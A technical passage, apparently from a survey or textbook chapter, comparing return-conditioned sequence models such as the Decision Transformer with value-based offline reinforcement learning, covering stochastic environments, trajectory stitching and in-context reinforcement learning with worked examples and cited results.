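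Value learning does not need near-deterministic dynamics or a well-chosen request. Its main requirement is that the network can represent the estimates its update rule produces. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that value learning with deep networks is often unstable in practice.

### Training again on the model's own attempts

The Decision Transformer trains once on a fixed dataset, while upside-down reinforcement learning alternates between collecting new attempts and training on them. The agent receives a command, such as a return to earn within a number of steps, and attempts it. The training procedure then relabels each attempt with the result it produced, as if that had been the command, and trains the model again to predict the actions. The Online Decision Transformer works similarly, with an added incentive to keep its actions varied.

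Repeated retraining can reduce the effect of luck. In the two-gamble example, if the model is always asked for a return of 1 and retrained only on its latest attempts, each round multiplies the odds that it takes the good gamble by nine. The odds rise from 1 to 9 in the original data to 1 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 81 to 1. But upside-down reinforcement learning also trains on attempts made under other commands. If half of the commands ask for a return of 0, the relabelled data still include lucky wins from the bad gamble. When asked for 1, the model then eventually takes the good gamble only 90% of the time, for an average return of 0.82 instead of 0.9.

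Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues analyse such repeated training in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), assuming unlimited data and a finite number of states and actions. They prove that it converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments. They also prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, the model's success at fulfilling commands stays close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For endless repetition, their proof requires further conditions, such as a unique optimal policy. A modified version of the method, which mixes some uniformly random action into the policy and resembles the Online Decision Transformer, doesn't need these conditions.

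The model's behaviour can be erratic when the environment isn't deterministic. In one example, its success at fulfilling commands appears to jump when the environment's probabilities change slightly. A designer who slightly misjudges those probabilities could therefore badly misjudge the model's performance. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019, had recommended this form of it only for deterministic environments. For others, he suggested basing commands on expected returns rather than the returns that actually occurred.

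### Requests for outcomes that chance does not drive

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the usual benchmarks hide the problem. D4RL's simulated bodies and the Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, so repeating a successful series of actions will usually succeed again. Much of the Decision Transformer's good performance therefore comes from being tested in such environments.

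They built three tasks that involve more chance. The simplest is a gambling game with three actions. One action wins 5 or loses 15 with equal probability, another wins 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, and the last always wins 1. The data come from an agent that picks actions at random. Conditioning perfectly on each possible return gives the following results.

| Requested return | What the model does | Average return |
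|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always takes the gamble for 5 | −5 |
| 1 | Takes the sure payment two thirds of the time and the gamble for 1 otherwise | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always takes the gamble for 1 | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always takes the gamble for 5 | −5 |

Even the best request loses money on average, although one action guarantees a profit. More data would not help, because these are the results with unlimited data.

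The other tasks are games. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of leaving the rightmost column alone, so an agent that attacks there recklessly can win by luck. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a board to merge equal ones, while new tiles appear at random.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, replaces the return in the training data with a number that luck affects much less. It builds on their proof that a perfectly trained model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if selecting the episodes with that outcome leaves the odds of the environment's responses unchanged. The gamble for 5 fails this condition because it wins half of the time in the full data but every time in the episodes that earned 5, which no policy could reproduce in the real game.

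ESPER works in three phases:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help another network to predict the environment's next state. The clusters therefore come to reflect what the agent did, and not how its luck turned out.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict the recorded actions given the state and this average, as in ordinary return conditioning.

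In the gambling game, ideal clusters would match the three actions, which have average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. Requesting a return of 1 would then select only the action with the sure payment.

The table gives each method's best average return. The maximum possible return in each task is 1. CQL is the value-learning method that Chen and colleagues also used for comparison.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
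|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the gambling game, the Decision Transformer scored close to the predicted −0.17, given that its three training runs varied by about 0.24. Despite its problem with luck, it beat CQL, a value-learning method, at Connect Four. ESPER did at least as well as both in every task.

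ESPER's final policy is still trained only to predict actions. The method does no value learning in the sense of building estimates from later estimates, because the averages come from the returns of complete trajectories. But the policy gains knowledge about consequences through its labels, and preparing those takes more than action prediction. One network learns how the environment responds to actions, which makes it a world model, though the finished policy never uses it. Another learns what return to expect from each kind of behaviour.

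### Critics and better alignment with the request

Most later fixes to the Decision Transformer addressed a different fault, its weak response to the requested return. RADT, a return-aligned variant from 2025, adds an attention layer to each transformer block to strengthen that response, but it does not add a value function. A stronger response does not solve the problem of luck. In the example with a sure payment, a model that responds perfectly to a requested return of 1 gambles every time.

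Other variants add a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. Yang and Zhang describe several of them. QDT and the critic-guided CGDT train a critic in advance and use it to relabel the returns or to correct for biases in the dataset. QT goes further and builds the critic into the policy's training. With â for the action that the model outputs and η for a weight, it minimises the average of

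‖â − a‖² − η Q(s, â).

The first term is ordinary action prediction. The second favours actions with a high estimated value, whether or not the recorded agent took them. Yang and Zhang found that methods of this kind reach high scores but tend to take high-value actions regardless of the request. They therefore improve on the recorded agents but are less able to pursue goals on request.

Yang and Zhang's own Q-ALIGN DT, which penalizes a model when a higher request leads to a lower-valued action, is designed to keep both. In the sure-payment example, an accurate critic would value the sure payment at 0.9 and the gamble at 0.1. The penalty would therefore discourage a model from taking the sure payment when asked for 0.9 but gambling when asked for 1. The action-prediction term would still favor the gamble in that case, so the outcome would depend on the weights of the two terms.

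The critic learns by value learning, and its estimates assume that the next action is the one the model would output given a higher request. Yang and Zhang also prove that, when the requested score is very high and the data cover every action, the model's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value. The model then acts as a value-learning policy would, and the request is useful mainly for asking for a lower score.

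They tested the method on D4RL, where chance plays little part, so the results do not show how well it works when high scores come from luck. Their theoretical argument starts from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' results but leaves out the terms for chance and return coverage, so it covers only the error from limited data.

### Advantage conditioning on robots

A robotics company, Physical Intelligence, has used a related method on real machines. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arms. They replaced the requested return with a label for each action, based on its *advantage*, which is how much better things went after the action than the situation had led one to expect:

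A = rewards over the next N steps + V(situation N steps later) − V(situation now).

V is a separate network's estimate of the return from a situation onwards. Each step subtracts 1 from the return and a failed attempt subtracts a large penalty, so V roughly measures how far the robot is from finishing. The training input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if an action's advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to predict all the actions in the data, good and bad, given these labels. During use, its input always includes the positive label.

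The same Bayes' rule applies, with "this action was an improvement" in place of "this episode returned R". Amin and colleagues use a known result that reweighting a policy in this way cannot make it worse, as long as actions with a higher true advantage are more likely to be labeled improvements. Requesting a return has no such guarantee, as the sure-payment example showed.

How much luck affects the label depends on how the label is calculated. In that example, the recorded agent earns 0.5 on average, so the true advantage is +0.4 for the sure payment and −0.4 for the gamble. With labels based on these averages, the model would always choose the sure payment. But a recorded episode contains only one outcome, and a winning gamble gets an estimated advantage of +0.5. With labels based on single outcomes and a threshold of zero, the model would still gamble about one time in 11. In the two-gamble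 example, it would do no better than a model asked for a return of 1. Estimating V reduces the effect of chance events more than N steps ahead, because V averages over them, but luck within the next N steps can still affect the label.

The robot also practises tasks. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. Both networks then train again on everything collected so far, with the corrections always labelled positive. Training on this experience more than doubled how many times per hour the robot succeeded at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and it cut the failure rate on these tasks by more than half. One model made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

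The gains came partly from new attempts and human corrections, but the labels seem to have contributed too. Amin and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed a more standard reinforcement learning method that used the same robot data. They compared it only with other models, so the results do not establish that the robot became better than the people who demonstrated the tasks.

This method lies between action prediction and full value learning. V learns from the returns that followed each situation, not from its own estimates for later situations. Amin and colleagues accept that this is less powerful than learning a Q-function, but chose it because it was simple and reliable. However, the advantage does use an estimate for a later situation, which is the central idea of value learning. The network that moves the arms still learns by predicting recorded actions, and a separate,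 smaller network is used to judge which of those actions were worth repeating.

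## Combining parts of different trajectories

In a world without chance, a perfectly trained return-conditioned model can achieve any return that its data cover. But the best possible return may be higher than any recorded agent earned. To achieve it, a policy may have to combine parts of different trajectories.

### A junction and three trajectories

Suppose agents start at A or C, and some pass through a junction, M. The data contain equal numbers of three trajectories.

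| Start | First step | What the agent did next | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, to M | Turned north | 0 |
| A | Right | Nothing, as the episode ended | 0.3 |
| C | To M | Turned south | 1 |

The best route from A goes left and then turns south at M, for a return of 1. No recorded agent took this route, although each of its steps is in the data.

Value learning finds the route by working backwards. Turning south at M is worth 1, so going left from A is also worth 1, while going right is worth only 0.3.

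A return-conditioned model doesn't find it. When asked for 0.3, it goes right, as every agent that earned 0.3 from A did. When asked for 0, it goes left and then north. When asked for 1, it has no data showing what to do, because no agent that started at A earned 1.

Plain cloning does better than this. A clone that sees only its present location goes left from A half the time. At M it turns south half the time, because half of the agents there did. It earns a return of 1 in a quarter of its attempts and 0.4 on average. Conditioning on return does worse because the return also carries information about where an agent came from. At M, a return-to-go of 0 selects the agents from A, and a return-to-go of 1 selects the agents from C.

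A user could get around this by asking for 0 at A and then 1 at M, but would have to know the route already. Even that fails with a Decision Transformer that sees its whole history, because no agent that reached M from A turned south.

### Why more data does not help

The example is a variant of one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use to argue that return conditioning cannot, in general, stitch trajectories together, even with infinite data. In their version, every recorded trajectory from the starting state earns 0. More episodes from the same agents would only add copies of the same three trajectories. Return conditioning fails here because the return-to-go label for the step left from A reflects that agent's mistake at M, and training never compares that label with what other agents earned from M.

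Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove two versions of this claim. Both concern deterministic environments and data that include every action in every state. One theorem covers models that see only the current state and the return-to-go. Zhou and colleagues construct two environments that have different rewards but produce identical training examples. Any such model falls short of the best return by at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

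The other theorem covers Decision Transformers with a history of any length. In its proof, the data contain two mediocre trajectories with equal returns and different first actions. If the requested return is higher than either trajectory's, the model chooses between the two first actions at random, so it sometimes picks the wrong one. The proof assumes that a model mixes the recorded behaviours when given an unfamiliar request, which a real network might not do.

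Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested how real networks extrapolate, using a simulated point that moves around a walled area. In an easy version, some recorded trajectories went up from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the simple return-conditioned network that doesn't take past steps as input, did almost as well as the value-learning methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely and kept going up, as every recorded agent with the same history had done.

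In a harder version, a third group of trajectories went to the right from the start, and RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the usual behaviour until it reached a place where trajectories in the data led to the goal. One value-learning method, TD3+BC, also struggled, possibly because its cloning term led it to imitate the misleading trajectories.

### When good trajectories are too rare

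Sometimes the best return can appear in the data, but only with a very small probability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in an environment with no randomness, which we can picture as a choice between two rooms. In the good room, the correct action earns 1 per step, and in the other room it earns 0.5. A wrong action ends the rewards. The recorded agents entered each room equally often, but chose the correct action only 10% of the time in the good room and 50% in the other.

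Suppose a user requests a return of 5. An agent in the good room earns exactly 5 with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9, or about 0.000009. In the worse room, it needs ten correct actions to earn exactly 5, and the probability is 0.5¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.0005. The second probability is 54 times as high, so the model enters the worse room about 98% of the time.

To make the model prefer the good room and earn well there, the user has to request a return above H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The worse room cannot produce a return that high. But fewer than one in 10^(H/2) recorded trajectories earns that much, so the model needs on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories to learn from, or about ten billion for a 20-step episode.

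Value learning needs only individual transitions in which the correct action in the good room earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent there. About 5% of trajectories contain such a transition, so a few hundred trajectories would almost certainly be enough.

Neural networks had the same difficulty when Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained them on 100 random walks around a goal. In one version, each step inside a ring around the goal gave a reward of -1, so even walks that reached the goal usually had poor returns. Return-conditioned models trained on these walks never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, although IQL, a value-learning method, still did better. With a gradual reward, the returns of even unsuccessful walks show which of them went in the right direction.

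### Stitching as a kind of generalisation

The Decision Transformer's shortest-path experiment seems to contradict these results, because the model joined pieces of different random walks. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, point out that people use "stitching" for several abilities. These include finding good routes that are rare in the data and finding routes that the recorded agents would never take, no matter how long they continued.

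Random walkers behave the same way at a node regardless of how they reached it, so every possible route would eventually appear in their records. The shortest-path experiment therefore tested only the ability to find rare routes. In the junction example, however, agents from A always turn north at M, so the best route never appears.

Ghugare and colleagues study the harder ability, combining parts of different trajectories, in models that are given a destination instead of a return. They treat it as a kind of generalisation in which the model has seen the starting place and the goal, but never in the same trajectory. A model that generalises in the ordinary sense, from a sample to more cases of the same kind, may still fail on these new pairs.

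The AntMaze tasks in the D4RL benchmark are a weak test of this ability. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing already appear together in D4RL's maze data. A recorded agent's direction of movement also depends largely on its location, so a model can often choose correctly while ignoring the goal.

They therefore collected new data in six of the benchmark's mazes, three with a rolling ball and three with a four-legged robot. Each recorded agent travelled between random places within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The test trips started in one region and ended in another. RvS and a Decision Transformer given goals both performed poorly.

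Ghugare and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer ten times as much data in the ball mazes, for a total of 10 million transitions, but its success on the new pairs hardly improved. Adding layers to the transformer had no effect.

A smaller experiment shows how a model can pass such a test without combining parts of different trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers on the same data from a world with five states. The three that solved the stitching task always went up from the starting state, whatever the goal. The seven that failed always went right when given the test goal, whatever state they were in. Both patterns fitted the training data perfectly. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten models failed.

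### What the repairs add

Ghugare and colleagues create the missing pairs by changing the training labels. Their method takes a recorded action, with a place the agent later reached as its goal, and finds another trajectory that passed near that place. It sometimes replaces the goal with a place further along the other trajectory. In the junction example, the step left from A leads to M, and the agent from C went from M to the southern exit. The method therefore adds a training example in which the goal is the southern exit and the correct action at A is left.

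This improved RvS on five of the six mazes. Across ten environments, including some where the model received only images, the largest improvement was a factor of 2.5. In one of these environments, the model was given a target return. Two recorded agents had each collected a different key, and the target in the test was 2, which required both keys. The relabelling needs a measure of which states are close to each other. It connects the trajectories before the model is trained on them, and the model still learns only to predict actions.

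QDT uses Q-learning to relabel the training data, so this connection comes from value learning. In the junction example, value learning estimates that M is worth 1, so the step left from A is labelled 1 instead of 0. A request for 1 at A then has a matching training example, but value learning has already identified the step left as the way to get 1.

The Elastic Decision Transformer changes how much history the model uses. At each step, it estimates the highest return achievable with histories of different lengths and keeps the length with the best estimate. At M, the estimate is 0 with the history that includes A and 1 with M alone, so dropping the history would let the model turn south. At A, however, the best return estimated from the data is still 0.3, so the model would probably go right and never reach M.

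In *Evaluating Stitching Capabilities of RvS Transformer Algorithms*, Chen, Suresh and Varshney compared several such methods on AntMaze. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, with two datasets for each size of maze. They ran the Elastic Decision Transformer only once per dataset.

| Method | Small mazes | Medium mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 and 60.6 | 1.3 and 5.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
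| Elastic Decision Transformer | 66 and 91 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Waypoint Transformer | 67.1 and 65.3 | 61 and 64 | 68.7 and 73.2 |

The Waypoint Transformer uses a separate network to predict where an agent heading for the goal will be 30 steps later, and takes that location as an intermediate target. But the method also receives the goal's location, while the other two receive only a requested return. An RvS model given the goal reached it in 32% to 37% of attempts in the large mazes, so part of the advantage probably comes from having the goal's location. Ghugare and colleagues' criticism of the maze data applies here too, since the model may have seen many of the test routes in training.

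Zhou and colleagues' repair, model-based return conditioning, adds a full world model. It works in three steps:

1. One network learns to predict the next state and reward, and another clones the recorded agents using only the current state.
2. The clone acts inside the learned model, and the method keeps the simulated trajectories whose predicted returns exceed the best recorded return.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these simulated trajectories.

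In the junction example, the clone would take the best route in a quarter of its simulated episodes from A. If the method compared these episodes only with recorded episodes from A, it would keep those that took the best route and discard the rest. The final policy would then have examples of this route to learn from, which the original data lacked.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a maze where some recorded trajectories took a detour to the goal and others started along the shorter route but stopped halfway. Their method averaged a return of 91.5, higher than the best recorded trajectory's 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, and cloning the top 10% of trajectories averaged 54.0.

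They also tested it on three simulated robot tasks. Some recorded episodes completed only the first part of a task, such as opening a drawer. Others started with that part done and completed the rest, such as grasping the object inside. Only the second part earned a reward.

| Task | Model-based return conditioning | CQL (value learning) | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
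| Pick up an object and put it in a tray | 48% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Open a drawer and grasp the object inside | 51% | 11% | 0% | 38% |
| Close a drawer that blocks another, open the other and grasp the object | 68% | 34% | 0% | 61% |

Plain cloning succeeded in most attempts at the last task, while the Decision Transformer succeeded in none. This fits the junction example, where a clone can switch from one agent's behaviour to another's, but the training data has no examples of a high return from the start. The two models had different architectures, so requesting a high return may not explain the whole difference.

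*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) argues that several earlier fixes, including Q-learning relabelling and the Elastic Decision Transformer, still have limited ability to combine parts of different trajectories. Its method has the model estimate the probability of reaching a goal and then maximise that probability.

All of these methods start from the same kind of recorded steps, so the data already contained the information needed for stitching, scattered across trajectories. A model can learn to predict actions from returns or goals without connecting that information. The successful fixes connect it using a distance measure, value estimates or simulated episodes. A large sequence model might also learn how actions change states as a by-product of prediction, but there is little evidence from return-conditioned models that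 requesting a high return makes them use such knowledge.

### The limits of value learning

Value learning's ability to stitch doesn't always make it the better choice. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare worst-case guarantees for tasks where the total return is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy are

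cloning: (C − 1)H + SH/N

value learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

Here S is the number of states, H is the effective length of the task and N is the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour. It is 1 if the data come from that policy, and 2 if some of the policy's steps appear only half as often as they would in data from that policy.

As N grows, the bound for value learning shrinks to zero, while the bound for cloning keeps the term (C − 1)H. In a long task, even a small departure from the best policy can make the guarantee for cloning useless. But when C is exactly 1, cloning's worst-case performance is about as good as any method's can be. Real experts rarely meet this condition, because they make mistakes and may face different starting conditions later.

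Kumar and colleagues also find that value learning can outperform cloning when both use expert data, if only a few states require a particular action. In long tasks, value learning from sufficiently noisy data can even outperform cloning from the same amount of expert data. One plausible reason is that noisy data shows what happens after a mistake, which expert data rarely does.

Value learning also needs a more expressive network, because the network has to represent every intermediate value estimate and not just a good policy. If the estimates start at zero, the first update turns them into the immediate rewards, which may follow a much more complicated pattern than the final values. Zhou and colleagues construct a series of environments in which a two-layer value network has to grow in proportion to the number of states. In these environments, a return-conditioned network of fixed size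 is enough if the data include expert trajectories.

Value learning can also work poorly on small datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when only 25 human demonstrations were available for a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the Decision Transformer beat both of their value-learning methods. With 5,000 expert trajectories, value learning performed about as well as the Decision Transformer.

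Stitching is also usually harder than the junction example suggests, because the two trajectories there meet at exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) notes that this almost never happens in realistic tasks. Value learning can then connect trajectories only if its network treats similar states alike, so value learning also depends on generalisation.

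One experiment tested this in a grid world where an agent carries boxes to target squares. The agent learned to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. DQN, a value-learning method, did this almost perfectly with one box but never succeeded with four. The agent sometimes carried one box to the final quarter ahead of the others, which produced an arrangement it had never seen in training, and it did not recover even though it knew how to complete each half of the task.

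Another experiment used only familiar arrangements. In training, one of three boxes always started on its target, so the agent had to move only two. At test time, it had to move all three. Most of the methods succeeded, including some that learn the value of an action from what followed it, without using estimates for later states. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for methods of both kinds, whether or not they used such estimates, and network size mattered more than the kind of method.

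Ghugare and colleagues, by contrast, found that a deeper Decision Transformer stitched no better. Their models learned only to predict the actions in a fixed dataset, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience, and their networks estimated how well each action served a goal. The benefit of size may therefore depend on training a network to evaluate actions by their consequences.

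## Predicting an agent that is still learning

The Decision Transformer's Atari data came from an agent that got better as it played, but the model read at most a few dozen steps at a time, too small a part of one game to show the improvement. *Algorithm distillation* uses records long enough to show it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict a learner's next action across many episodes, then tested whether the model could learn a new task by trial and error while its weights stayed fixed. The paper calls this ability *in-context reinforcement learning* because the context, the record that the model receives as input, is the only thing that changes.

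### How algorithm distillation works

The method has three steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns many tasks separately, and the researchers save each full training history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last.
2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from the steps that came before it.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer's weights and place it in a new task with an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context as it acts, and the oldest ones drop out when the context is full.

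The training loss is the same as in behaviour cloning,

−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where oₜ is the present observation and hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards before it. The input contains no requested return, and nothing in the training estimates the value of an action.

The model's context has to cover several episodes because a learner's policy changes little within one. If the context covers only part of an episode, the model can predict well by continuing the same behaviour. If it shows three episodes with returns of 1, 3 and 5, the recorded learner would probably do slightly better in the next one, so predicting its actions accurately produces a slightly better policy than any in the context. When the model acts on these predictions, the better episode is added to its context, and the next can be better again. Laskin and colleagues found that the model needed a context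 of two to four episodes to learn nearly optimal behaviour in a new task, although the first signs of learning appeared at about one episode.

### New tasks with hidden goals

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks in which the observations don't reveal the goal, so the model has to find it through its rewards.

| Task | What the agent has to find | Length of an episode | Recorded learner |
|---|---|---|---|
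| Ten-armed bandit | Which of ten options pays best | 100 choices in total | UCB, which favours options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps | A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 steps | A3C |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D pool, from camera images | 50 steps | DQN |

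In the bandit tasks, odd-numbered arms had the best rewards in 95% of the training tasks, while even-numbered arms had them in 95% of the test tasks. The model still did nearly as well as UCB. A model that just preferred odd arms would have failed, so this one must have learned to use the rewards in its context.

For the other tasks, Laskin and colleagues used RL² as an approximate upper limit. RL² is a network trained with reinforcement learning, through direct interaction, to adapt quickly over several episodes. Although algorithm distillation learned only from records, it matched RL²'s final performance on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze.

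Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 combinations of key and door locations, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The model performed nearly optimally when tested on mostly new combinations. But if the training tasks were spread evenly, each square held the key in about 20 tasks and the door in about 20 others. The test therefore combined familiar locations in new ways, as in the stitching experiments.

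The number of training tasks also mattered. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat, and the best models had trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks. With few tasks, a model can presumably predict the records by memorising where each goal is.

A control experiment shows that the long context is not enough by itself. Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer, with the same context length, on expert trajectories only. In Dark Room and Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or fell as it gained experience. The experts had already learned where the goal was, so their trajectories contained no searching. The transformer improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where agents start at random squares, sometimes near the key.

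When given a record from partway through a learner's training, the expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of performance in the record, while the algorithm distillation model kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

### Learning faster than the recorded learner

In the grid tasks and Watermaze, the model needed far fewer steps to learn a new task than the algorithm that produced its training data. Part of this gain arises because the algorithms ran 16 or 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the comparison counts the steps of all the copies. The model learned from each copy's history separately and acts as a single agent.

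To remove this advantage, Laskin and colleagues recorded A3C with one copy on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They trained a model on only every tenth episode, and it again learned much faster than A3C.

Thinning the history probably works because A3C is slow to use what it has found. One visit to the key reveals where the key is, but A3C needs many small weight updates before it goes there reliably. In the thinned record, ten episodes' worth of updates separate each episode from the next, so a model that predicts this record skips most of the delay.

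The model learned faster than the recorded agent, but A3C and DQN still reached slightly higher final performance. The comparison also leaves out the steps taken to generate the training data, about 200 million for the single-copy data if every episode ran to its full length.

### Predicting the best action instead

If skipping ten episodes helps, a model could skip to the end of learning and predict the best action directly. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) to do this on many tasks. Each training example contains a record of interactions with a task, which can be random, and a state from that task. The label is always the best action in that state.

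In a new task, the model can read an existing record and take the action it predicts is most likely to be best. It can also start with no record, sample actions from its predictions and add the results to its context. It then explores, although it was never trained to, because its predictions are uncertain until it has evidence.

We can see why with a two-armed bandit. The left arm wins with probability 0.5 in every task. The right arm wins with probability 0.9 in 40% of tasks and 0.1 in the other 60%. The label is the better arm, so it is "right" in the first group of tasks and "left" in the second. A perfectly trained DPT predicts "right" with the following probabilities.

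| Record so far | Probability that the right arm is best |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Any number of pulls of the left arm | 40% |
| One pull of the right arm, which lost | 7% |
| One pull of the right arm, which won | 86% |
| Two pulls of the right arm, which both won | 98% |

The fourth row, for example, is 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86.

Before any pulls, the right arm wins 42% of the time on average. An agent that always takes the arm with the higher average would stay with the left arm and win half the time. DPT tries the right arm in 40% of its first pulls, and its later pulls depend on the results. As results accumulate, its win rate approaches 66%, the rate of an agent told the best arm in advance.

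This procedure is *posterior sampling*, a known method of reinforcement learning. A posterior sampler calculates how probable each possible task is, given the record. It draws one task according to these probabilities and takes the action that would be best in it. With D for the record and τ for a task, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a is best | D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(a is best in τ),

summed over the possible tasks. DPT learns the left side of this equation directly, without having to list the tasks or calculate their probabilities.

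A model trained on expert data does poorly on the same bandit. Suppose every recorded agent was told the best arm and pulled it each time. A model that predicts these agents also starts with the right arm 40% of the time. But in its data, any agent that pulled the right arm once kept pulling it, even after a loss. The model therefore treats its own first guess as evidence about which arm is best. It keeps pulling the right arm however often it loses, and wins only 47% of the time.

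Lee and colleagues' proof that DPT matches posterior sampling does not apply to such records, because it requires the actions in the context to depend only on what the recorded agent had observed. For tasks with several steps, the proof covers only a modified DPT that also takes its earlier choices in the episode as input, which keeps its choices consistent with a single guess about the task. Lee and colleagues describe the original DPT as a convenient approximation of this version.

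The resulting guarantee limits *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. The limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The limit is also proportional to how much more common a task is in testing than in training, so the proof guarantees nothing for a task that could never have occurred in training.

### What the best-action labels provide

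On five-armed bandits, DPT performed as well as UCB and Thompson sampling (posterior sampling for bandits). Lee and colleagues also tested bandits whose rewards followed a shared pattern. The recorded interactions came from Thompson sampling that ignored the pattern. DPT did much better than this method and nearly matched an algorithm that was given each arm's relevant features.

DPT was tested in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room on 20 goals kept out of training. Random movement in these tasks earned an average reward of 1.1 per 100-step episode. After reading a record of such movement, DPT earned 61.5. If the record included a step onto the goal, DPT went straight there. Algorithm distillation did worse with random records because it is trained to improve on the behaviour in its context, not necessarily to jump to the best policy.

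DPT also combined parts of different trajectories. In one test, its context showed experts reaching two familiar goals, and it found a path to a third goal that had never been a training task. The Decision Transformer struggled with this kind of problem, although its tests used much larger mazes.

The improvement over the recorded interactions is large, but the labels contain the best actions for the training tasks, so someone has to solve each task before the model can learn from it. This is easy in a simulated bandit or a small grid, where the designer sets the goal, but hard for most tasks of practical interest.

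Lee and colleagues partly relaxed this requirement by using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained a separate PPO agent on each of 80 tasks, then trained a model only on records of these agents. Given a context from an agent's training history, the model learned to predict what that agent would do at the end of its training. It did about as well as the model trained on optimal labels, and still better than algorithm distillation.

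*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes such methods within one framework, where one algorithm produces the context and another provides the actions to predict. When the same learning algorithm does both, the model imitates that algorithm's learning. When the second algorithm is instead given the best action, the model has to infer that action from the context, and this inference makes it explore.

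### Whether imitated learning counts

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) argue in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that it is unsurprising that a model trained on learning histories behaves like a learning algorithm, because researchers trained it to do so. They find it more surprising that learning procedures also appear in networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards only good actions or accurate value estimates.

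This is a fair point about where the ability comes from, but it doesn't make the ability less usable. Someone who learns long division by copying worked examples can divide numbers that appeared in none of them. Similarly, a model that has copied a learning procedure can find goals that no recorded agent reached. This is different from pursuing a goal on request, because the model discovers the goal from rewards instead of being given it by the user.

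Because of this origin, the result doesn't show that a model trained on competent agents will learn how to learn, and the expert-only control suggests that it usually won't.

The forum post *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* questions whether the model performs reinforcement learning. It suggests that the model may just copy an earlier successful run, or that less random sampling may favour successful behaviour. Copying could explain much of the success in Dark Room, where every episode starts at the same square. In Dark Key-to-Door the starting square varies, so repeating the same moves would fail, but a simple rule such as "wander until a reward arrives, then return to that square" would still work well. This rule is a way of learning from experience, although a much narrower one than A3C or DQN.

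Laskin and colleagues' evidence about the network's internals does not show which procedure the network uses. They show that it attends to steps from several earlier episodes, which would be expected under either explanation. They describe the method as model-free, meaning that it chooses actions without predicting their consequences, but they did not test whether the network represents future steps.

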